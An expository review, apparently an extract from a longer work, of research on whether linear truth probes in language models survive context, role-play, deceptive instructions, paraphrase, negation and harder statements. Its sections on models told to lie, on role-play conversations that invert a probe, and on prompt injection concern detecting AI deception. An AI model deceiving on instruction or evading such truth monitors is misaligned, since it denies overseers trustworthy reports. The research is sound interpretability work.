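Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of evidence in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by placing premises before the probed statement, which they call the hypothesis. One of their two datasets, EntailmentBank, comes from school science questions. One prompt starts with a question about which month has the shortest period of daylight in New York, with December and June as the options. The statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" follows, labeled correct, and then the answer "June", labeled incorrect.

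They ran every prompt twice, once ending in "correct" and once in "incorrect", and read the activation at that last word. If the probe's outputs for the two endings are $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, they assign the hypothesis the probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 + p^{+} - p^{-})$, which is 0.5 when the ending makes no difference. A prompt that asks for a judgement of correctness can itself affect a probe, so these are not quite bare statements.

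Some probes were trained on prompts without premises, and others on prompts that affirmed the premises. The table gives average probabilities for Llama2-7b on the science questions, each at the layer where the probe was most accurate. An entailed hypothesis is one that the premises support, here the right answer, and a contradicted hypothesis is a wrong answer.

| Probe | Training prompts | Entailed, premises affirmed | Entailed, premises denied | Contradicted, premises denied | Contradicted, premises affirmed |
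|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Mass-mean | no premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mass-mean | premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The first logistic probe's average score for entailed hypotheses fell from 0.78 when the prompt affirmed the premises to 0.59 when it denied them, even though the probe's training data contained no premises. A probe that responded only to the sentence type would give a hypothesis the same score in both cases. Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by premises, and there does not seem to be one.

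This result is evidence against the view that the probe follows sentence types, but it doesn't test the prediction about occurrences, which requires a context that changes whether the hypothesis is true. Denying the premise only supplies misleading evidence. New York's shortest day falls in December whatever a prompt says about the city's latitude. The probe therefore seems to follow something like the model's estimate of the answer given the text. That estimate apparently doesn't depend on the text alone, because right answers still scored higher than wrong ones after denied premises (0.59 against 0.41). The model may have learned the answers in training, or the denial may only partly affect its estimate.

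In the other dataset, SNLI, the context comes closer to changing what a sentence says. The prompt gives a premise describing a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". Without the premise, it isn't clear which children the hypothesis is about. The logistic probe trained without premises did badly here, averaging 0.67 for entailed hypotheses when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.71 when it called the premise incorrect. Training with premises helped only somewhat, with averages of 0.90 and 0.81. SNLI is also a flawed test, since one can often guess the right label from the hypothesis alone. A probe related to the method of Burns and colleagues reached 63% accuracy on it but showed no sensitivity to the premises.

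### Text that shouldn't matter

Schouten and colleagues then asked whether the probes respond to context *consistently*. Their yardstick is the premise effect, $PE = p(h; q^{+}) - p(h)$, the change in the hypothesis's probability when an affirmed premise comes before it. Four error scores express other changes as multiples of it:

$$E_1 = \left|\frac{p(h;\tilde{q}) - p(h)}{PE}\right| \qquad E_2 = \left|\frac{p(h;q') - p(h)}{PE}\right|$$

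$$E_3 = \max\left(\frac{p(h;q^{-}) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right) \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h;q^{-}) - p(h;q^{+})}{PE}\right|$$

$E_1$ replaces the premise with a string of random characters $\tilde{q}$, and $E_2$ replaces it with an unrelated premise $q'$. Neither replacement should have any effect, so both scores should be 0. The other two scores use a denied premise, $q^{-}$. $E_3$ should be 0 if the model relies on what the text asserts, because denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more probable than it was alone. $E_4$ should be 0 if the model instead relies on its own assessment of the premise, because it should then make no difference whether the text affirms or denies it.

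Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after an affirmed premise, 0.6 after the same premise denied and 0.7 after random characters. The premise effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. $E_1$ is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so the random characters raised the score two thirds as much as the affirmed premise did. $E_3$ is about 0.33 and $E_4$ about 0.67. These two add up to 1 whenever the score after the denied premise lies between the score alone and the score after the affirmed premise.

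For the logistic probe trained without premises on the science questions, $E_1$ was 1.04 and $E_2$ was 0.90, so on average random characters moved the probe's output about as far as a relevant premise did. Training with premises lowered both ratios, to 0.52 and 0.58. The larger Llama2-13b was not consistently better. The ratios become very large when a hypothesis's premise effect is close to zero. Schouten and colleagues trimmed the extremes before averaging, but I would still not rely on the second decimal place.

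Irrelevant text changes neither the claim nor the evidence for it, so its effect on the probe's output is an error under any account of what the probe tracks.

The same probe had an $E_3$ of 0.21 and an $E_4$ of 1.36, so its output depended mostly on what the prompt asserted. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, seems to strengthen this dependence. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the original to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise.

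In a last experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed Llama2-13b's activations instead of the text. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the end of an affirmed premise towards the false end of the truth direction. Hypotheses that the premise entailed then scored lower, and hypotheses that it contradicted scored higher, with a largest change of about ten percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that one statement's position along the direction affects the position of a later, related statement. But the effect is small enough that the premise may also affect the hypothesis in other ways.

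### How far context turns the direction

A fixed probe can also fail because context changes the direction that separates true from false. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this for individual statements. They instructed a model to support a statement in one prompt and to refute it in another, and recorded the activation just before the answer. For a true statement, the supporting answer is the true one; for a false statement, the refuting answer is. The "truth vector" $v$ is the activation for the true answer minus the activation for the false one. They computed it without context ($v_{\text{nc}}$) and with context ($v_{\text{c}}$), and compared the two by their angle and their relative size:

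$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}} \cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\|v_{\text{c}}\|\,\|v_{\text{nc}}\|}\right) \qquad \text{relative size} = \frac{\|v_{\text{c}}\|^{2}}{\|v_{\text{nc}}\|^{2}}$$

In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, but it never reached zero. After the middle layers it usually levelled off, though in three models it grew again for political fact-checks and for passages written to contradict what a model had learned in training.

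Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In the last layer of the Llama model, the relative size ranged from 1.01 for political fact-checks to 1.34 for passages that agreed with the model's training. But in Mistral it was 0.85 for the political fact-checks.

Adarsh and colleagues compared relevant context with five sorts of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages that belonged to other statements. The results depended on the model:

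| Model | Extra turn from contradicting passages, compared with irrelevant text |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 to 22 degrees |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12 to 17 degrees |
| Qwen3-4B | −1 to 9 degrees |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 to 5 degrees |

In the two smaller models, relevance showed up more in the vector's magnitude than in its angle. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that activations with fewer dimensions leave less room for separate directions, but the four models come from four families and so differ in more than size. Relevant text did not always have the larger effect. When the context was a company description from a legal dataset, irrelevant text turned Llama's vectors 3 to 11 degrees further than relevant text did.

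Suppose that a statement's vector lies exactly along a fixed probe's direction when there is no context. If context turns the vector by $\theta$ and multiplies its length by $r$, the gap between the probe's scores for the true and false answers is multiplied by $r\cos\theta$. With $r = 1.2$ and $\theta = 60°$, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its original size even though the vector is longer. At 90° the gap disappears, and beyond 90° the false answer scores higher.

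However, relabelling a true statement as false reverses both $v_{\text{c}}$ and $v_{\text{nc}}$ and leaves their angle and relative size unchanged, so these two measures don't depend on which statements are true. They measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Pushing activations along these vectors reliably flipped the models' outputs, as expected if the vectors represent the coming answer. The study provides good evidence that a fixed direction will fit less well once context is added, but little evidence about how models represent the truth of the input.

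### Role-play and fiction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a fixed direction. They gave Google's Gemma 3, in its 27-billion-parameter version, yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and read the activation at that word. A logistic regression learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise how well it did in a given context, they took the score $\phi$ of each factual answer, subtracted the score of the non-factual answer to the same question, and added up the differences:

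$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

A negative margin means that the probe has the answers the wrong way round.

In the first experiment, the user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples follow. Before the game, a direction learned without any context cleanly separated true from false answers to new science questions. By the end of the game, the true and false answers had switched sides along that direction.

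Lampinen and colleagues concluded that this direction might reflect which answer the model treats as appropriate, normally the factual one. The direction could also reflect whether the answer is true given what it means in the conversation. If both sides understand that "Yes" now stands for "No", then answering "Yes" to the question about sound means that sound *cannot* travel through a vacuum, which is true. A probe that followed the occurrence would be right to reverse its label, and the researcher's label would be wrong because it depends only on the words. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

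To find a more stable direction, they added opposite-day prompts to the training data and kept the original labels. They then replayed two scripted conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions, but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation.

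The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

Part of the consciousness result could come from the questions changing meaning during the conversation. In "Do you experience qualia?" (felt experience), "you" might refer to Gemma at the start and to a conscious character by the end, so "yes" could be true of the character. This explanation works less well for claims about chakras, whose truth doesn't depend on who is being addressed.

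Two further experiments point towards role-play. When a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the classification along the direction switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, caused very little change. A story about a conscious language model caused somewhat more, though still much less than the conversations had. This difference is reasonable if the direction tracks occurrences, because a question asked after a story has ended is normally about the real world, whereas a conversation in character has no similar point where the fiction ends.

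So the probe passes the test for fiction but fails the one for role-play if the standard is actual truth, and passes both if the standard is what the current speaker would call true. The evidence comes from a handful of conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Even so, the inversion matters for testing probes, because someone who checked this one during the chakra conversation with only science questions would have found nothing wrong.

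### Instructions to lie

Telling a model to lie seems a simpler way to separate truth from what the model says. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to assess statements as "True" or "False" under a neutral instruction, an instruction to be honest, and an instruction to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched the facts for 97% of simple affirmative statements under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less consistently.

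Linear probes could predict the required answer under every instruction, and did so best around layer 14 in the Llama model. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves its information about the facts and changes only its choice of answer, late in processing. There is good evidence that the model preserves this information, because no probe could have recovered the distinction between true and false statements if the model had lost it.

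But the experiment doesn't show whether the truth direction flips. It used a separate probe for each instruction, and under the deceptive instruction the correct label for a true statement was "False". Reversing all the labels in a dataset only reverses the sign of a linear probe's weights, so the probe would succeed whether true statements had stayed on the same side of the activation space or moved to the other. Testing for a flip would require applying the probe trained under the honest instruction, unchanged, to activations under the deceptive one.

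They also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Switching to deceptive instructions changed the average feature values far more than switching from neutral to honest instructions did, with the largest changes between layers 10 and 16. Because these averages combine true and false statements, they show that the model's state differs when it is told to lie, but not whether it represents a particular statement's truth differently.

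### The same claim in different words

The prediction about propositions requires the opposite test, in which the wording changes but the claim does not. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging clauses to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using three methods to separate true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small non-linear network, and the model's own probabilities for answering that a statement is true or false.

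To put all these changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right\}$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the subword tokens. If a model gave each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The paper treats high perplexity as a sign that a text is unlike the training data, and checked this on OLMo, whose training data are public.

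On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all three declined as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.64 for the model's own answers. With the non-linear probe, AUROC fell at similar rates for most models, but it barely fell for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (−0.07) and fell fastest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (−1.53). The slopes are best read as rough, because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same probe on Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU, a set of exam questions.

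Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so their method tests whether the activations still separate true from false along at least one direction. They did not check how a probe trained on "Lyon is in France" labels "Lyon est en France".

A decline is therefore more informative than a success. If even a retrained linear probe can't separate the altered statements well, the original probe can hardly do better, and it must be giving different labels to some pairs of statements that make the same claim. But if the retrained probe succeeds, the original may still fail. Negation, for example, had no effect on the AUROC of the retrained non-linear probe, although probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones.

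It's also doubtful that every alteration preserved the claim. With enough typos in a city's name, a reader can't identify the city, and the sentence no longer makes a definite claim. Translation is a better test. For the Llama model and the non-linear probe, it did not measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced AUROC more than its perplexity would suggest, judging by the other changes. However, machine translation introduces errors of its own, and the study includes no ordinary paraphrases such as "Lyon is located in France". Haller and colleagues say that it is hard to generate these automatically with the same meaning and sufficiently unusual wording. The results are therefore evidence that the probes don't give every version of a claim the same label, but they don't show how well the probes would work on the rewordings people actually use.

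### Does the model represent propositions at all?

A probe could hardly follow propositions that the model doesn't represent. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues that current language models don't represent propositions, and that this is the main reason they make things up. He reasons that a system must represent truth to say only what is true, and that it must represent propositions to represent truth, because propositions are what is true or false. But he holds that language models represent meaning at the level of subword tokens and have no structure that stores a fact together with its truth value.

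He sets a demanding standard for what would count. A proposition must be a discrete, recombinable unit that

- has a definite semantic value, such as true, false or a probability,
- can be found and changed independently of others, and
- has a link, through training or design, to a state of affairs that one can verify.

Mácha's best evidence concerns independence, which he requires only between propositions that are independent in reality. In one experiment he cites, researchers corrected a model's false belief about the capital of Namibia, and the correction made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If each fact had its own place in the model, changing one should not affect an unrelated one. The effect of unrelated premises in Schouten and colleagues' experiments looks like a similar failure. They also found that shifting a premise moved a hypothesis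 that followed from it, but this is not a failure, because the truth of the premise bears on the truth of the hypothesis.

The weak point in Mácha's argument is the claim that models represent meaning only token by token. The activation at a full stop can carry information about the whole preceding statement, as Marks and Tegmark found when they swapped activations between prompts. Mácha accepts that models represent atomic propositions, though spread over a great many vectors, and he cites probing studies that found directions associated with truth. He objects that such representations become entangled, but this concerns their format and doesn't establish that they are missing.

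He also rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that a model's middle layers could hold propositions, partly because he thinks these layers come from post-training. That reason is mistaken, since the initial training on text already sets the weights of every layer, and Schouten and colleagues studied models with no instruction tuning.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses the question more directly. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", its method decodes WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations. The method first probes individual positions for items such as names and occupations. It must then match each name to an occupation, since a text with the occupations swapped would contain the same items. For this it uses a "binding subspace", a part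 of the activation space in which the activations for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar and those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not.

An earlier method, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), starts instead from a candidate proposition about the contents of a beaker described in a text. The method writes the proposition as a sentence, encodes it with a language model, and compares the result with the average activation over the words that introduced the beaker. A classifier then selects the final contents that fit best. Although those words come at the start of the text, their activations can reflect the final contents because these models, unlike those usually probed for truth, let earlier positions draw on later ones.

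Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish, as one would expect if they follow the proposition rather than the wording. The decoded propositions also stayed faithful to the text in three settings where the model's output did not, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input to divert the model). However, the method covers only a closed world with a fixed list of relations and properties. It also meets only part of Mácha's standard, since decoding a proposition doesn't show that one could change it without disturbing others.

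WorksAs(Greg, nurse) also lacks a truth value in the sense that matters for a truth probe. The method recovers the text's claim that Greg is a nurse, and the model has no other information about him that could show the claim is wrong. To assess "Lyon est en France", a model must both understand the sentence and recall where Lyon is. This may be why the propositions could still be decoded after translation into Spanish, while the separation between true and false statements weakened. A model can represent the same claim in two languages but retrieve the relevant fact more reliably in one of them.

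## Do probes survive negation and harder questions?

Negation is a good test of what a probe detects, because adding "not" to a statement such as "Paris is in France" reverses its truth value but doesn't change the association between the city and the country. Probes have often failed this test. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the probe, the model, or the layer the activations came from.

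### Worse than guessing

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, a LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. Like the original, it was a small non-linear network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on affirmative statements about six topics and tested it on a seventh, either scientific facts or companies. Then they tested it on negated statements from the test topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they retrained it after adding the affirmative statements from the test topic and negated statements from the other of those two topics.

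| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, retrained | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing on the negated statements, about half of which were true. Retraining helped surprisingly little, even though the training data now included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of negations. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

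One candidate on their list, the property of being true and containing no negation, doesn't fit these numbers very well. A probe that tracked it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means the probe is wrong more often than right, so it must have learned something that correlates with *falsehood* in negated statements.

The method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels, failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on statements paired with their negations, and its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to recognise negation, which is enough to make the two probabilities in each pair add up to one. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the affirmative and negated activations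 separately, but that step didn't work here.

### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark suggested that models might represent two features, truth and close association. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't separate the two, because both correlate with the "true" label in those statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals, with an affirmative and a negated dataset for each. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and they read layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. They approximated the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

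$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of the dataset. The number $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is the polarity, +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues chose the two vectors by least squares, minimizing the total squared distance between the approximations and the real activations.

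The product $\tau_{ij}p_i$ is the truth value that the statement would have without its "not". "The city of Lyon is not in France" is false and negated, so its product is (−1) × (−1) = +1, the same as for "The city of Lyon is in France". For statements about cities, $t_P$ therefore shows whether the city is in the named country, which is very close to Marks and Tegmark's "close association". A probe that relied on $t_P$ would fit the kind-level reading.

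### Why the labels reverse

After we subtract the dataset's average, the formula gives $t_G + t_P$ for a true affirmative statement and $-(t_G + t_P)$ for a false one. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements takes the difference between these, so its direction is

$$\theta = 2(t_G + t_P)$$

For negated statements, the formula gives $t_G - t_P$ if they are true and $-(t_G - t_P)$ if they are false. The average gap between the scores of true and false negated statements is therefore

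$$\theta \cdot 2(t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the gap is negative, and the false negated statements score higher on average than the true ones. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero.

In the invented example below, $t_G$ is (1, 0). The vector $t_P$ is (0, 2) in the "strong" columns and (0, 0.5) in the "weak" ones. The probe's weights are $t_G + t_P$, since halving $\theta$ doesn't change the order of the scores.

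| Statement | Label | Activation, strong $t_P$ | Score | Activation, weak $t_P$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Lyon is in Peru | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 |
| Lyon is not in Peru | true | (1, −2) | −3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| Lyon is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |

The derivation doesn't assume that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal, because the terms containing $t_G \cdot t_P$ cancel. Bürger and colleagues don't require this either, and make the vectors orthogonal only to draw them as the axes of a plot. The fitted vectors are still fairly close to orthogonal. Each nearly coincides with one of the first two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the dataset averages vary most. The cosines are 0.98 and 0.97, so the angle between the vectors is between 64 and 116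 degrees.

The derivation assumes that the formula describes the averages correctly and that the probe is a mass-mean probe. A logistic regression with weights $w$ reverses its labels when $w \cdot t_P$ is larger than $w \cdot t_G$, so the reversal depends on $w$ as well as on the lengths of $t_P$ and $t_G$.

The formula alone is not evidence that models have a general truth direction, because it can fit any two vectors. If one vector is the gap between true and false affirmative statements and the other is the gap between true and false negated ones, a quarter of their sum can always serve as $t_G$ and a quarter of their difference as $t_P$. Unless the two gaps are close to opposite, $t_G$ will also separate true from false statements of both sorts on average. Evidence for a general truth direction has to come from statements not used in the fit.

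When one topic was held out of the fit, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1 for most topics, both affirmative and negated, while $t_P$ scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark's true and false number comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not $t_P$, as if the model treated them as neither affirmative nor negated. A classifier based on $t_G$ correctly labelled 98% of the "larger than" statements and 99% of the "smaller than" ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

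They also tested the classifier in German, using 50 statements from each topic and their negations. A native speaker had checked the translations. Accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than in English. They used the classifier trained on English without retraining it, whereas Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered dataset. Their result is therefore better evidence that a probe can classify a claim the same way when its wording changes, although average accuracy doesn't show that each statement and its translation received the same label.

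A good direction can still give wrong labels if the cut-off is wrong. The classifier got about 200 city statements wrong, all of them false statements that it labelled true, although true and false city statements separated perfectly along $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues had tried to allow for this by giving the classifier a second input indicating whether a statement is affirmative or negated, so that the cut-off could differ between the two.

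### The choice of layer

Poulis and colleagues tested whether the two-direction account holds outside the layer that Bürger and colleagues chose. They trained logistic regression probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and give most detail for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new affirmative ones. On negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, they separated true from false statements well in both forms.

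They also measured each direction's share of the truth-related variance, which is the variance that remains after averaging the true statements and the false statements within each dataset. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. At layer 12, it was about 0.33 for each. By layer 16, $t_G$ had the larger share and $t_P$'s share was shrinking.

If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to $\|t_P\|^2$ and $\|t_G\|^2$. A mass-mean probe's gap on negated statements, as a fraction of its gap on affirmative ones, is then

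$$\frac{\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2}$$

At layer 7 the fraction is (0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38), or about −0.58. True affirmative statements should score above false ones, and true negated statements should score below false ones by more than half that margin. At layer 12 the fraction is 0, so the probe should do no better than chance on negated statements, and after that it becomes positive. This is only an illustration because the actual probes used logistic regression, but the reversal and recovery come in the expected order.

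Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure appears partway through the model's processing and isn't a general property of truth directions. They also describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but a probe that captured only polarity couldn't separate true from false statements in the affirmative dataset, where every statement has the same polarity. The early probes more likely capture whether the city and country belong together. If so, the model retrieves that association first and applies the "not" a few layers later.

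Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles further on, and in the same direction in later layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports the reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, and $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ exactly when this cosine is negative. A general direction built from both had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

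The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though. They used the last layer and two others close to it, where one would expect the model to have already applied the "not". Their experiment also differed in using an older model, non-linear probes and the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, and in measuring accuracy, which depends partly on the cut-off. Nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

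Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negated statements mainly because of the model. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negations. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. The distinction the probes detected came from the model's training, since on statements about animals they had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama 3.1 but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the same model had random weights.

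They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient test. They also read only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in all the smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, that is about where $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal shares and an affirmative probe should score near 0.5 on negated statements. Small differences between topics could then decide which ones pass. A probe at a deeper layer of the same model might have passed on all six topics, so the results can't distinguish a weak model from a badly chosen layer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 does look weak in its own right, because true and false statements hardly separated at the chosen layer for any topic except Spanish vocabulary.

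### "And" and "or"

Probes trained on simple statements also work on compound ones, such as "It is the case both that Lyon is in France and that Lima is in Peru". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics, and the probes' AUROC was above 0.5 on every set of "and" and "or" statements. On three topics, the scores were noticeably higher for "and" than for "or". Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones in the training data improved the separation of true and false compound statements, and that adding compound statements made little further difference. Long and colleagues found that accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B was highest at layer 16 for a test collection that included compound statements, and at layer 14 for simple statements.

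However, a probe could do well on compound statements by counting correct pairings of a city with a country. In an "and" set, true statements contain two correct pairings and false ones contain at most one. In an "or" set, true statements contain at least one and false ones contain none. A probe that counted pairings would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on each set without representing the difference between "and" and "or". It would misclassify statements only if it had to use the same cut-off for both sets, because one correct pairing makes an "or" statement true but not an "and" statement. A high AUROC on compound statements is thus weaker evidence for the statement-level reading than a high AUROC on negated ones.

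Compound statements also seem to have some structure of their own. Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the training activations and then trained new probes. A probe trained on affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. Adding "and" statements to its training data made it work again on compound statements about other topics, even though it could not use either of the removed directions.

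### Counting and arithmetic

In the other part of their study, Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder instead of negating them. They used nine tasks and measured difficulty by the number of steps needed to check a statement. The examples here are new but follow their templates.

| Task | Example | What checking it requires |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Lyon is in France. | one fact |
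| F1 | The city of Lyon is not in Peru. | one fact and a negation |
| F2 | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Lima is in Peru. | two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Lyon. | counting over two cities |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Lima, Bonn, Oslo. | counting over five cities |
| F5 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Munich, Lima, Bonn, Oslo, Paris. | two counts over six cities |
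| A1 | 12 + 30 = 42. | one operation |
| A2 | (12 + 30) − 5 = 37. | two operations |
| A3 | (12 + 30)/(9 − 2) = 6. | three operations |

All the "F" tasks require the same knowledge of where cities are, so a model that can do F0 should not fail F4 for lack of facts. In the arithmetic tasks, false answers differ from the right one by 1 to 10, so they can't be spotted by their size.

Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for F0 to F3 in the early to middle layers. For F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks, true and false statements became separable only in later layers, and the probes were less accurate on most of these tasks. A probe trained and tested on F4 had an AUROC of about 0.82.

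Probes trained on one task often failed on a harder one. At layer 25, the F0 probe worked well on F1 and F2 but much worse on F4 and F5. Even a probe trained on the harder F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4. In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

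Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find where the difficulty with counting begins. AUROC dropped when the list reached three cities and changed little at four and five. Longer sentences alone would have produced a steadier decline. Poulis and colleagues suggest that two cities need no counting, because a model can check whether both are in the country.

That shortcut could also explain the score of 0.57. A probe trained on F3 may have learned only whether the listed cities belong to the named country. With a list of five, that isn't enough to determine whether the statement is true. If a statement claims that exactly two cities are in Germany, a third German city makes it false. F4 is therefore harder than F3, but it is also a different kind of claim, one in which the association between cities and countries no longer indicates truth. The design doesn't separate the effects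 of these two differences.

### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments so far, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the colon. For F0 to F2, the truth directions from these prompts were almost at right angles to those from bare statements in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the new prompts, sharply at some layers for F0 and F1 and consistently for the counting tasks.

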